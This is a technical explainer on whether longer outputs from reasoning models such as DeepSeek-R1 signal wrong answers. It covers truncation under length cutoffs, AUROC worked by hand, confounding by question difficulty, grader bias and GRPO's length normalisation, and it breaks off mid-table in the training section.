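# Response length as a signal of error in reasoning models, and the effect of length cutoffs on reliability

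## How a response ends: correct, wrong or unfinished

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 made the approach famous in 2024, though OpenAI kept o1's working hidden. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, showed its working in full, and researchers soon noticed that on competition mathematics, wrong answers tended to follow longer working than right ones. If that holds widely, length could warn of a mistake before anyone has checked the answer. Everyone who runs such a model also has to decide how much output to allow, and the pattern matters there because any limit cuts off the longest responses first.

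### Tokens, traces and sampling

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and 15,000 tokens are roughly 11,000 words (Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman, 2025, *CASTILLO*). At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The marker that ends a response is one of the tokens in the draw, so the length is not fixed beforehand.

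DeepSeek-R1 writes its working, which researchers call the reasoning trace, between two markers, and then gives the reader an answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the model has to find the total. It restates the problem and gets to 3 within a few sentences. It then rechecks the words "half that much", looks for other ways to read them, and rejects a reading in which "half" refers to the total, arriving at 3 each time. After that the trace closes, and a solution of a few lines follows. With no tight limit, DeepSeek-R1's traces on these easy problems averaged 1,388 tokens. Rechecking accounted for most of the difference in trace length between the four kinds of task that the paper compared.

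Response length normally means the trace and the answer together, though some studies count only the trace.

Random sampling usually makes one model's responses to the same question differ in length. Perez-Ramirez and colleagues measured this variation in 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) without reasoning training, taking ten responses to each prompt at fixed settings. The standard deviation of length averaged between 7% and 45% of the mean, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Response length also varies in reasoning models. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured only correct responses, from versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that they had trained further. On four mathematics tests, the lengths of those responses differed from the mean for their question by about 12% to 25% on average.

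The length of a trace can depend heavily on its first word, which is sampled at random and has nothing to do with how hard the question is. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied three small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. More than nine in ten of their traces on GSM8K open with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and those that open with "Okay" or "Alright" run much longer. To test whether the word itself mattered, the researchers took such long traces from the smallest model, kept the first 200 tokens, changed only the opening word to "To", and let the model continue. The average length of the rest of the trace fell from 1,461 tokens to 419, and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3%. The opening word can have this effect because the model computes each new token from all the text so far. When the researchers blocked the opening word's influence at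 the few positions most sensitive to it, the gap in length between "First" traces and "Okay" traces narrowed by 51% to 96%.

Models may also differ in how much a trace's length depends on the particular attempt. According to *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 can produce a short, efficient trace on one attempt at a problem and a long, floundering one on the next, whereas long traces from Qwen3 and its relative QwQ look more like a fixed style. This interpretation is tentative because it rests on two or three correct samples per problem.

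### Three outcomes under a cutoff

A cutoff, *C*, is the number of tokens at which generation stops, even if the response is unfinished. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) sort responses under a cutoff into correct, wrong and unfinished. The length at which a response would end without a cutoff is *T*.

- Finished and right: the response ends before *C*, and its answer matches the reference answer.
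- Finished and wrong: the response ends before *C*, and its answer does not match.
- Unfinished, or truncated: the response reaches *C* first. The record shows *C* tokens, and neither *T* nor the eventual answer.

When a response is truncated, its full length is unknown, beyond the fact that it reached the cutoff, and so is whether it would have ended in a correct or wrong answer. Statisticians call such a record right-censored. They use the same term for a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends, because the time and cause of death are not yet known. Jiang and colleagues build a statistical model of response length on this idea.

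How much the third outcome matters depends heavily on the model. Jiang and colleagues put 1,387 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, to ten open-weight models, ten times each, with a cutoff of 4,096 tokens. Here are three of the ten, with percentages worked out from their counts:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Right, of all responses | Right, of finished responses |
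|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 13,496 | 330 | 44 | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12,235 | 285 | 1,350 | 88.2% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11,815 | 1,778 | 277 | 85.2% | 86.9% |

When only finished responses are counted, Qwen3.5 9B matches the accuracy of a model more than three times its size. When all responses are counted, it is nine points behind that model and much closer to Qwen3 8B. Its accuracy without a cutoff can't be determined from either measure, but would be between 88.2%, if none of the 1,350 truncated responses would have reached a right answer, and 97.9%, if all of them would have.

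Some evaluations mark truncated responses wrong, as Liu and colleagues do when they score accuracy. This is fair if a user needs an answer within *C* tokens, because no answer arrived, but it is a poor convention for studying length. Truncated responses are the longest in any sample with a single cutoff, so marking them wrong creates part of the measured link between length and error.

A response's status shows whether it finished, but checking whether it is correct requires an answer key. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page of its developer documentation, lists one code for a response that ended naturally and another for a response that hit the limit. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models labels the second kind incomplete. OpenAI's models may use a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens on a hidden reasoning trace. If they reach the limit before producing any visible text, the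 customer pays for the tokens and gets no answer. OpenAI advises new users to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

### One question, three endings

Jiang and colleagues show three responses from one model to the same question, which asks for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. The correct answer is 97. They ran a compressed version of Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off and prompted it to reason step by step, so the reasoning appears in the response rather than in a separate trace.

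A short argument narrows the search. If an odd prime *p* divides 2019⁸ + 1, then 2019⁸ leaves a remainder of −1 on division by *p*, and 2019¹⁶ leaves 1. That can only happen when *p* − 1 is a multiple of 16. The first primes that qualify are 17, 97 and 113. The number 17 fails, because 2019⁸ leaves 1 there. For 97, square three times, writing ≡ for "leaves the same remainder on division by 97":

2019 ≡ 79
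2019² ≡ 79² = 6241 ≡ 33
2019⁴ ≡ 33² = 1089 ≡ 22
2019⁸ ≡ 22² = 484 ≡ 96 ≡ −1

So 97 divides 2019⁸ + 1. The right response used this restriction, checked the candidates and finished after 1,478 tokens.

The wrong response began with the same restriction but calculated the remainder of 6241 divided by 97 as 13 instead of 33. This gave 2019⁸ a remainder of 43, so the response ruled out 97, the correct answer. Because of this error, the response continued for longer, and after 3,032 tokens it returned 353, which is not a factor. Five other candidates lie between 97 and 353.

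The unfinished response tested small primes one by one and was still working on 43 when it reached 4,096 tokens. Its last recorded line gives a remainder of 14 where 41 is correct, but the error is harmless because either remainder rules out 43. Testing primes in this order is slow but does lead to 97, with ten more primes to test first. The response might have reached 97 if it had continued, though it could also have made a more serious error before then, such as at 47.

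If the cutoff had been 2,000 tokens, the wrong response would also have been unfinished. At 1,000 tokens, all three would have been unfinished, and stopping the first would have been a false stop, because it was going to end correctly. Jiang and colleagues chose these responses as illustrations, so the three are not evidence that wrong responses are generally longer.

### AUROC, worked by hand

Researchers often use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well length separates wrong responses from right ones. Here, it is the chance that a randomly drawn wrong response is longer than a randomly drawn right one. An AUROC of 1 means that every wrong response is longer than every right one, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that right responses tend to be longer.

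Suppose a model gives three right responses, of 800, 1,500 and 2,600 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 2,100 and 3,000. That makes six pairs of one wrong and one right response:

| | Right, 800 | Right, 1,500 | Right, 2,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 2,100 | wrong is longer | wrong is longer | wrong is shorter |
| Wrong, 3,000 | wrong is longer | wrong is longer | wrong is longer |

The wrong response is longer in five of six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair.

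AUROC depends only on the order of the lengths, so the result would still be 0.83 if the 3,000-token response were 30,000 tokens long. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, favour AUROC partly because it suits scores that are not probabilities, such as token counts. However, an AUROC of 0.83 does not show how likely a 3,000-token response is to be wrong, or where a cutoff should go.

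Truncated responses also complicate the AUROC calculation. If a sixth response is cut off at 4,096 tokens, excluding it leaves the AUROC at 0.83. Marking it wrong raises the AUROC to 8/9, or 0.89, because it is longer than all three correct responses, although nobody knows how it would have ended.

### Three questions about length

"Wrong answers are longer" can mean several things, and people often slide from one to another.

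Wrong responses tend to be longer than correct ones. Marjanović and colleagues took 50 traces from DeepSeek-R1 for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and one trace per problem for problems from GSM8K and from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. On all three, the wrong traces were longer on average. But these averages mix easy and hard questions, and a hard question can produce both long traces and wrong answers. Devic and colleagues report that length remains informative about correctness after they adjust for difficulty. He and colleagues compared responses to the same question and saw a clear effect only on questions that the model gets right some of the time. On those questions, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of the correct responses, and was lower for both shorter and longer responses.

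Whether length causes error is a separate question. Marjanović and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the long wrong traces. In some, the model starts with a wrong approach and makes one failed attempt after another, so the length is a symptom of the error, as it was with 353. In others, the model reaches the right answer but rejects it after a faulty check, so the error comes from continuing. Token counts cannot distinguish these cases. That requires changing the length and seeing what happens to the answers. When Liu and colleagues swapped the opening words, traces became far shorter and accuracy fell slightly. If length itself caused the errors, accuracy should have risen. However, they tested only one family of small models, and changing the opening word may change more than length.

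A length cutoff alone never creates a right answer, but it can raise accuracy among the responses that finish. In the AUROC example, a cutoff of 2,000 tokens lets only two of the five responses finish, both of them right. Accuracy among finished responses rises from 60% to 100%, while the number of right answers falls from three to two. Whether the cutoff improves results overall depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and on what the operator does with the tokens saved, such as making a second attempt.

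## Measuring whether wrong answers are longer

Anyone who can run a model on questions with known answers can check whether its wrong responses are longer than its right ones. The calculation is simple, but it is harder to make sure that the length cutoff, the grading or the way of combining responses did not create or hide the pattern.

### The basic comparison

To test whether wrong answers are longer, researchers can run one model at fixed settings on one set of questions, with a cutoff that few responses will reach. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) used a limit of 32,768 tokens for most of its models, and *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) used limits of up to 65,536. For each response, researchers can record the question, the length in tokens, whether the response finished, and the grade, then compare the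 median lengths of wrong and right responses. It helps to plot both distributions as well, because the medians can be far apart even when most of the responses overlap in length.

Next, sort the responses by length, divide them into bins of equal size, and calculate the error rate in each bin. Here is an invented example with 1,000 finished responses, 200 of them wrong:

| Length | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
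|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest fifth | 184 | 16 | 8% |
| Second fifth | 176 | 24 | 12% |
| Middle fifth | 166 | 34 | 17% |
| Fourth fifth | 152 | 48 | 24% |
| Longest fifth | 122 | 78 | 39% |

Errors are almost five times as common in the longest fifth of responses as in the shortest. But 61% of the responses in that longest fifth are right, and most of the wrong responses are in the other four bins. If two responses in the same bin count as a tie, the AUROC is about 0.69.

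Binning responses by length can also show whether accuracy is lower for both short and long responses, as He and colleagues found on some questions. In that case, a single AUROC can be near 0.5 even though length helps predict errors.

The precision of the comparison depends heavily on the number of wrong responses. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 medical exam questions. It reported that longer responses were more likely to be wrong and proposed 5,000 characters as a practical limit for trusting an answer. But R1 got 93 questions right, so almost any large group of its responses would have been mostly right, and there were only seven wrong responses to compare. With those numbers, a standard approximation would give an AUROC of 0.70 a 95% margin of about 0.22 either way, making it hard to distinguish from guessing. With 200 wrong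 responses and 800 right ones, the margin would be about 0.04.

That approximation treats every response as independent, so it understates the margin of error when a model answers each question several times. Ten responses to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 make 300 responses, but one hard problem can contribute ten long wrong ones. Resampling whole questions, with all their responses, gives a more accurate margin than resampling individual responses.

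### The pattern across models and subjects

The evidence is broadest in mathematics. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared response lengths on six benchmarks, using models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They ran each model ten times on the three smallest benchmarks and three times on the others. Longer responses were more often wrong, especially above 10,000 tokens. Responses close to the limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, as expected if many of them never reached an answer. But the trend also appeared among complete responses that ended well before the limit.

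Hochlehnert and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to be longer both in models that learned to reason by imitating worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and in those that learned by trial and reward (reinforcement learning). The pattern was stronger after reinforcement learning. The base versions of Qwen2.5-Math, which had neither kind of reasoning training, showed only a slight difference in length.

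Newer and larger models show the pattern outside mathematics too. Braun and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), Omni-MATH (olympiad problems), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) and TriviaQA (factual questions). They took three responses per question and excluded any that hit the length limit or contained no readable answer. On every benchmark, the median wrong response was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one.

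Those factors overstate how cleanly length separated wrong answers from right ones, because the two distributions overlapped substantially on all four benchmarks. Braun and colleagues concluded that length is useful in aggregate but not enough to judge a single response. Averaged over the benchmarks, the AUROC of length alone was 0.70 for Gemma 4 and 0.68 for each of the other two models. The invented table has a similar AUROC, and an error rate close to those of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, so it illustrates this level of separation fairly well.

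The stronger models were right most of the time in all these tests except the hardest mathematics, but they were mostly wrong on one chemistry benchmark. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) gave 38 open-weight models 5,111 questions about molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a string of text. For example, a model might have to count the rings, list the atoms in them, or write a molecule that meets certain conditions. The ten best entries in the ranking got between 16% and 48% of the answers right, and wrong answers were significantly longer on average for all ten.

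The strength of the pattern can also vary with task complexity. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. One of their benchmarks, HiToM, uses stories in which characters move an object between containers and leave the room. The simplest questions are about where the object really is, and the hardest are about where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 98.8% on the simplest questions to 19.6% on the hardest.

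R1's errors on HiToM clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and long wrong responses became more common as the questions added layers of belief. The difference in length between wrong and right responses was smaller on ToMATO, which has at most two layers, and least apparent on ToMBench, which has one. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that long deliberation fails on complex tasks, but question difficulty alone could explain both the length and the errors.

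### Longer traces with slightly better scores

On one task, the relationship between length and error is weakly reversed. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) gave models the text of 292 academic papers, each built around a diagram of causes and effects. They left out the diagram and asked the models to reconstruct it. Another language model scored each reconstruction by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (how much of the reconstruction is valid) with recall (how much of the original diagram it recovered).

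Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged an F1 of 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 on the longest. But across all its traces, the correlation between length and F1 was only 0.096, with a p-value of 0.10, so chance could plausibly explain it. The correlations for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 were statistically significant, at 0.168 and 0.163, but length accounted for less than 3% of the variation in either model's scores. QwQ 32B and GLM 4.7 had smaller positive correlations that were not significant.

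This is weak evidence that longer traces are better, but none of the five reasoning models showed the usual pattern of longer traces being worse. DeepSeek-R1 is the most informative case because its wrong responses were longer in competition mathematics and on HiToM. The same model can therefore show opposite relationships between length and accuracy on different tasks, so a length threshold from one task may be useless or harmful on another.

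One possible reason is that the models' main error here was leaving out causal links. Most of the links that Claude Opus 4.5 proposed were valid (a precision of 0.85), but it recovered few of the links in the original diagrams (a recall of 0.31). Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to find missing links, and F1 gives partial credit for each one, whereas a competition problem has a single answer and no partial credit.

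Retrying failed requests may also have affected the result for Claude. When a request to a closed model returned no answer, Saklad and colleagues repeated it. If some of those failures came from traces that ran too long, the retries replaced long failures with responses that contained an answer.

Evidence on closed models is scarce partly because many have hidden reasoning traces. Saklad and colleagues limited their length analysis to models with visible traces, which excluded GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. Gong and colleagues left out OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini for the same reason. But measuring length doesn't require the text. OpenAI bills for hidden reasoning tokens, and customers can use that token count in the same comparison.

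None of these studies covers coding or agents that carry out multi-step tasks. The pattern may not hold there, since an agent's output also grows with the number of steps a task requires.

### Truncated responses marked wrong

Marking truncated responses wrong inflates the link between length and error, and this may have contributed to the theory-of-mind result. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model's settings allowed it. That is about 8,200 characters at roughly four characters per token, within the range where R1's errors clustered. If the limit applied to R1, some of those errors may be truncated responses. The increase with complexity could then partly reflect more frequent truncation on harder questions.

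The first check is to count the truncated responses in each length bin. If they make up most of the errors in the longest bin, the cutoff is producing much of the link between length and error. The second check is to compare only finished responses, as Braun and colleagues did from the start.

Leaving out truncated responses can also bias the result, because it removes the longest responses from the sample. The remaining data understate the link between length and error if most of the truncated responses would have been wrong, and overstate it if most would have been right. Calculating the AUROC twice, first counting every truncated response as wrong and then counting every one as right, gives the full range of possible values. In the earlier example of five finished responses and one truncated one, the AUROC is 0.89 if the truncated response would have been wrong and 0.63 (5 of 8 pairs)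 if it would have been right.

When the range is that wide, only a higher cutoff can narrow it. Resuming the truncated responses under the higher cutoff is enough, provided that the software can continue each one from where it stopped. Restarting them would draw new responses, some of them short, and the longest ones would again be missing from the sample.

### Graders that respond to length

A grader can also create the pattern by making more mistakes on long responses. Suppose a model gives 500 short and 500 long responses, and 80% of each group are correct. The grading software fails to find the final answer in 40 of the 400 correct long responses and marks them wrong. The measured error rate is 20% for short responses and 28% for long ones, even though length is unrelated to correctness.

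The grading method can bias scores towards longer or shorter answers. A rule that accepts any response containing the reference answer favours long final answers, which have room to mention several candidates. A rule that measures word overlap with a short reference tends to penalise long answers. A language model acting as judge may give higher scores to longer or shorter answers for reasons that are hard to identify.

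According to Braun and colleagues, Santilli and colleagues showed in 2025 that evaluations can go wrong when an uncertainty score and the grading method share a bias related to length. If the grader wrongly marks long answers as incorrect, any score that rises with length will appear to predict errors, but some of those errors will be the grader's. When length itself is the score, the grader's bias alone is enough to produce an association between length and error.

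Exact grading removes much of this risk. In the chemistry benchmark, software computes each correct answer from the molecule's structure, so the length of a response cannot affect its grade once the software has extracted the model's answer. But extraction can fail. Bartmann and colleagues found that the best models' outputs often had a valid format 80% to 90% of the time, while even the top entry was right less than half the time, so most of the errors were wrong answers rather than formatting failures. The badly formatted outputs may still have been unusually long, and repeating the length comparison without them would test this.

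The choice of evaluation software can change a model's score by several percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same 7-billion-parameter model, s1.1, on AIME 2024 in two standard evaluation packages and got 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. A second model scored 26.6% in both. Such packages differ in their prompts, how they run the model, and how they extract answers, so grading may not explain the whole gap. But a gap this large is a good reason to read some of the responses marked wrong.

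Saklad and colleagues compared four candidate judge models and found correlations of 0.78 to 0.91 between their scores, but judges that agree this well may still share a bias toward length. The judge in this study was given the paper and the two diagrams but not the trace, so a long trace could influence it only through the diagram the model produced.

Braun and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a padding test of uncertainty scores. For 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, they kept Gemma 4's answer fixed and filled its reasoning with up to 20,000 tokens of counting (1, 2, 3 and so on). Scores that add up a value for every token rose as the filler grew, although the answer's correctness had not changed. Scores that average over tokens moved towards the value for the filler.

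A grader can be tested the same way, by adding irrelevant text to responses known to be right, grading them again, and checking whether any grades change. It also helps to have a person regrade a sample from the shortest and longest bins, looking only at the final answers. If the person overturns more grades in one bin than in the other, the grader is sensitive to length or to something correlated with it.

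Researchers testing another warning signal can check whether it largely reflects length. Braun and colleagues sorted each model's responses on each benchmark into ten bins by length, calculated the AUROC within each bin, and averaged the results. The AUROC for length itself dropped from 0.69 to 0.52, as expected, because responses in the same bin have similar lengths. TokUR, a method that reruns the model with small random changes to its weights, fell from 0.70 to 0.60. Average entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, fell only from 0.67 to 0.66. Much of TokUR's apparent advantage therefore came from length.

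### Pooling models, tasks and settings

When responses from different models are combined, wrong answers can be longer than right ones even if length is unrelated to correctness within each model. Suppose that model A always writes 1,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time, while model B always writes 5,000 and is right half the time. If we combine 100 responses from each, the median length is 5,000 tokens for wrong responses and 1,000 for right ones, and the AUROC is 0.74. The ratio of medians, 5, is larger than any that Braun and colleagues reported.

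Their ratios pool three models, which may distort them. On TriviaQA, the lengths have a second peak because the models typically write different amounts. All three were right on 81% to 82% of the questions, so differences in accuracy between them cannot have created much of the association. However, when a distribution has two peaks, a small shift can move the median from one peak to the other and make the ratio look large. On Omni-MATH, Magistral was right 60% of the time, against 81% for Gemma 4 and 87% for Qwen3.5, so any difference in typical length could have raised or lowered the pooled ratio. The AUROC figures for the separate models are safer evidence, and they show the pattern in all three.

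Pooling tasks has the same effect. Hochlehnert and colleagues show the trend in histograms that combine all six mathematics benchmarks. The smallest model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output got 85% of MATH-500 right but 29% of AIME 2024. If it also writes more on AIME problems, the combined histogram will show longer wrong responses even if length is unrelated to correctness within each benchmark.

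Settings need the same care, because many models let the user choose the reasoning effort. In the chemistry tests, Bartmann and colleagues found that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B was right 26.5% of the time at medium effort and 47.5% at high effort. Suppose every high-effort response is longer than every medium-effort one, and length is unrelated to correctness within each setting. Pooling equal numbers of responses from the two settings would then give an AUROC of 0.39, so right answers would tend to be longer in the pooled data only because of the difference in effort.

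Pooling effort settings would mislead in the opposite direction for o3 on HiToM. Gong and colleagues measured an accuracy of 83.8% at the lowest effort and 69.3% at the highest, so wrong answers would look longer.

To check for this, one can calculate the AUROC separately for each combination of model, task and setting, then average the results. If the pooled AUROC is much higher than that average, the difference comes from the mix of responses. In the example of models A and B, the separate AUROCs are both 0.5.

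## Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question

Questions differ in difficulty even within one model, one test and one setting. Hard questions tend to need longer reasoning and produce more errors, so wrong answers can be longer on average even if length doesn't predict correctness on any single question. Difficulty is then a confounder, a third factor that affects both length and correctness.

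### How difficulty creates the pattern

Suppose a model answers three questions 20 times each, with these invented results:

| Question | Length | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 9 | 1 |
| Easy | 2,000 | 9 | 1 |
| Medium | 4,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Medium | 6,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 1 | 9 |
| Hard | 14,000 | 1 | 9 |

On each question, the longer responses are right as often as the shorter ones, so the AUROC within each question is 0.5. But across all 60 responses, the wrong ones average 8,967 tokens and the right ones 3,367, and the AUROC is 0.86. Length would still be a useful warning of error here, because responses to the hard question tend to be longer, but it wouldn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

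Difficulty lengthens responses, including correct ones. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) took ten responses per question from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model (trained on R1's output) and DeepScaleR, a further-trained version of it. On MATH, DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on the questions that both models always got right, and 2,833 on the questions that only DeepScaleR always got right, which were probably harder. All of these responses were correct, so errors cannot explain the extra length.

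The link between difficulty and length was less regular on questions that a model never got right. DeepScaleR wrote less on the MATH questions that neither model ever solved (5,846 tokens) than on those that only it ever solved (6,646). Su and colleagues call this underthinking, meaning that the model stops too early on problems beyond its ability. The distilled model did the opposite, writing 6,500 tokens on the questions that neither model ever solved and 5,412 on those that only it ever solved. A limit of about 8,000 tokens also narrowed the differences in length among these hard questions.

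Pooling all the questions gave large gaps between right and wrong responses in three of the four combinations of model and test:

| Model | Test | Right, mean tokens | Wrong, mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| DeepScaleR | MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 |
| Distilled DeepSeek 1.5B | GSM8K | 667 | 842 |
| Distilled DeepSeek 1.5B | MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 |

Some of each gap must come from difficulty, and these averages can't show how much.

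### Sampling each question several times

The remedy is to take several responses to each question and compare lengths only within a question. The measure is the mean length of a question's wrong responses minus the mean length of its right ones, averaged over the questions. In the invented table, this difference is zero for all three questions.

The comparison can only use questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If each response has a chance *p* of being right, the chance that *n* responses include both right and wrong answers is 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A question that the model gets right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of producing both in 10 responses, and a 92% chance in 50. Taking more samples therefore brings in more of the easy and hard questions. Questions that the model never solves are excluded however many samples one takes, and they often have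 the longest responses.

In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) compared right and wrong responses to the same problems, using DeepSeek's distilled models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They took 150 mathematics problems, 30 from each of five collections, generated ten responses to each, and dropped the problems that a model always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining problems, wrong responses averaged 5,541 more tokens than right ones for the smaller model and 5,910 more for the larger. These differences are large, since the larger model's responses averaged between about 5,000 and 11,400 tokens on four of the five collections.

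The length limit may account for some of this. Yi and colleagues used a limit of 16,000 tokens in their evaluations and don't report how many of the wrong responses reached it. If truncated responses counted as wrong, some of them might have been right with a higher limit. Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but not of truncation.

A few problems with very large differences could also produce an average gap, so it helps to count the problems that show the pattern. *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah et al., 2025) reports this count for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, on AIME 2025. Among the questions with both right and wrong responses, longer responses were more likely to be wrong on 72%. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) repeats this figure without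 naming the model, which makes it seem to apply to reasoning models in general.

The 72% figure comes from one model on a test with 30 problems, some of which did not get both right and wrong answers. If 25 of them did, 72% would be 18 problems, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Longer responses were also not more likely to be wrong on the other 28% of problems with mixed results.

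### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Comparing two averages can miss errors among the shortest responses. To look for these errors, Su and colleagues ranked the ten responses to each question from shortest to longest and calculated the accuracy at each rank. Each rank contains one response to every question, so the questions are equally difficult at every rank.

Accuracy peaked at or near the shortest response. On MATH, the shortest response was the most accurate for DeepScaleR, and the second shortest was the most accurate for the distilled model. On GSM8K, the most accurate was the second shortest for DeepScaleR and the fourth shortest for the distilled model. The shortest response was right on more than 60% of the questions for both models on both tests. The limit of about 8,000 tokens probably exaggerates the drop in accuracy at the longest ranks, where truncated responses collect,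 but it can't explain why the shortest responses were less accurate than slightly longer ones in three of the four cases.

Marjanović and colleagues found a similar curve for DeepSeek-R1. They divided the 50 traces for each AIME 2024 problem into five bins by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. They then rescaled each problem's lengths from 0 for the shortest trace to 1 for the longest, and the average across problems showed the same curve. This scale depends heavily on each problem's single longest trace, so the position of the peak in the average means little.

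Their multiplication test shows why the curve appears only on questions of medium difficulty. R1 multiplied pairs of numbers with the same number of digits, with 40 pairs for each digit count and six attempts at each pair. With up to six digits, it was always right, however long the trace was. Above twelve digits, it was almost always wrong. Accuracy rose and then fell with trace length only for numbers of seven to eleven digits.

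The curve also appeared in two newer models, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Marjanović and colleagues ran on AIME 2024 and MATH-500. R1 and Qwen3 both recheck their work repeatedly, often starting with "Wait". The gpt-oss traces were much shorter and had no such loops, but its wrong answers were still longer on average than its right ones. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on R1's repeated rechecking.

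These curves agree with the same-question results from He and colleagues. They don't show that a long response would have been right if it had stopped earlier. Showing that requires experiments that deliberately change the length.

### Comparing questions of similar difficulty

A control that takes less compute is to sort questions into difficulty levels and look for the pattern within each level, which can work with a single response per question. Devic and colleagues did this with 10,000 questions from DeepMath, a collection of math problems that OpenAI's GPT-4o rated for difficulty. They tested OpenThinker2-32B, a model trained on R1's reasoning traces, which answered 86.3% of the questions correctly.

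Correct responses grew steadily longer as the difficulty rating rose, which the confounding explanation predicts. But length also distinguished wrong responses from right ones better than chance within every difficulty level. It tended to do so less well on difficult questions where the model's accuracy was low.

This control is weaker than comparing answers to the same question. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings may not match what OpenThinker2 gets wrong, and a level can contain some questions OpenThinker2 always solves and others it never solves. Differences in difficulty within a level could then produce part of the remaining pattern.

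Shrivastava and colleagues based their difficulty rating on a model closer to the one being tested, Phi-4-reasoning-plus. They sorted the AIME 2025 problems into four groups by the accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning, the same model before reinforcement learning. They then divided Phi-4-reasoning-plus's responses to the two hardest groups into quarters by length. On the hard group, it got about 73% right overall but only 52.1% in the longest quarter. On the very hard group, the figures were 26.6% and 17.2%.

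For most of the models in that study, accuracy on the hard group was highest among responses of about 12,000 to 16,000 tokens. The best lengths in Su's experiment, which used easier questions and different models, were far shorter, so this range can't be used to choose a good length for other models or questions.

The evidence doesn't establish Shrivastava and colleagues' conclusion that verbosity, rather than difficulty, is the main cause of errors in long responses. Each group contains only seven or eight problems, which still differ in difficulty. The longest quarter of responses in the very hard group also averaged 27,500 tokens under a limit of about 31,000, so some were probably truncated.

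### Length bias in the training formula

If the pattern remains after controlling for difficulty, it may come from training. Many reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were trained with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning whose formula treats long and short responses differently.

In GRPO, the model writes a group of *G* responses to one question, and each gets a reward *r*, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the response did than the rest of its group:

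*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

It then adjusts the model to increase this quantity, shown here without the terms that keep each adjustment small:

*J* = (1/*G*) × Σᵢ (1/*L*ᵢ) × Σₜ *A*ᵢ *ρ*ᵢₜ

Here *L*ᵢ is the length of response *i*, and *ρ*ᵢₜ is the probability of token *t* under the adjusted model, divided by its probability when the response was written. Training makes the tokens in a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The bias comes from dividing by *L*ᵢ.

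Take a group of two right and two wrong responses. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The table shows the push on each token, in units of 1/10,000 and leaving out the factor 1/*G*, which is the same for all four:

| Response | Dividing by its own length | Dividing all four by 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +10 | +1 |
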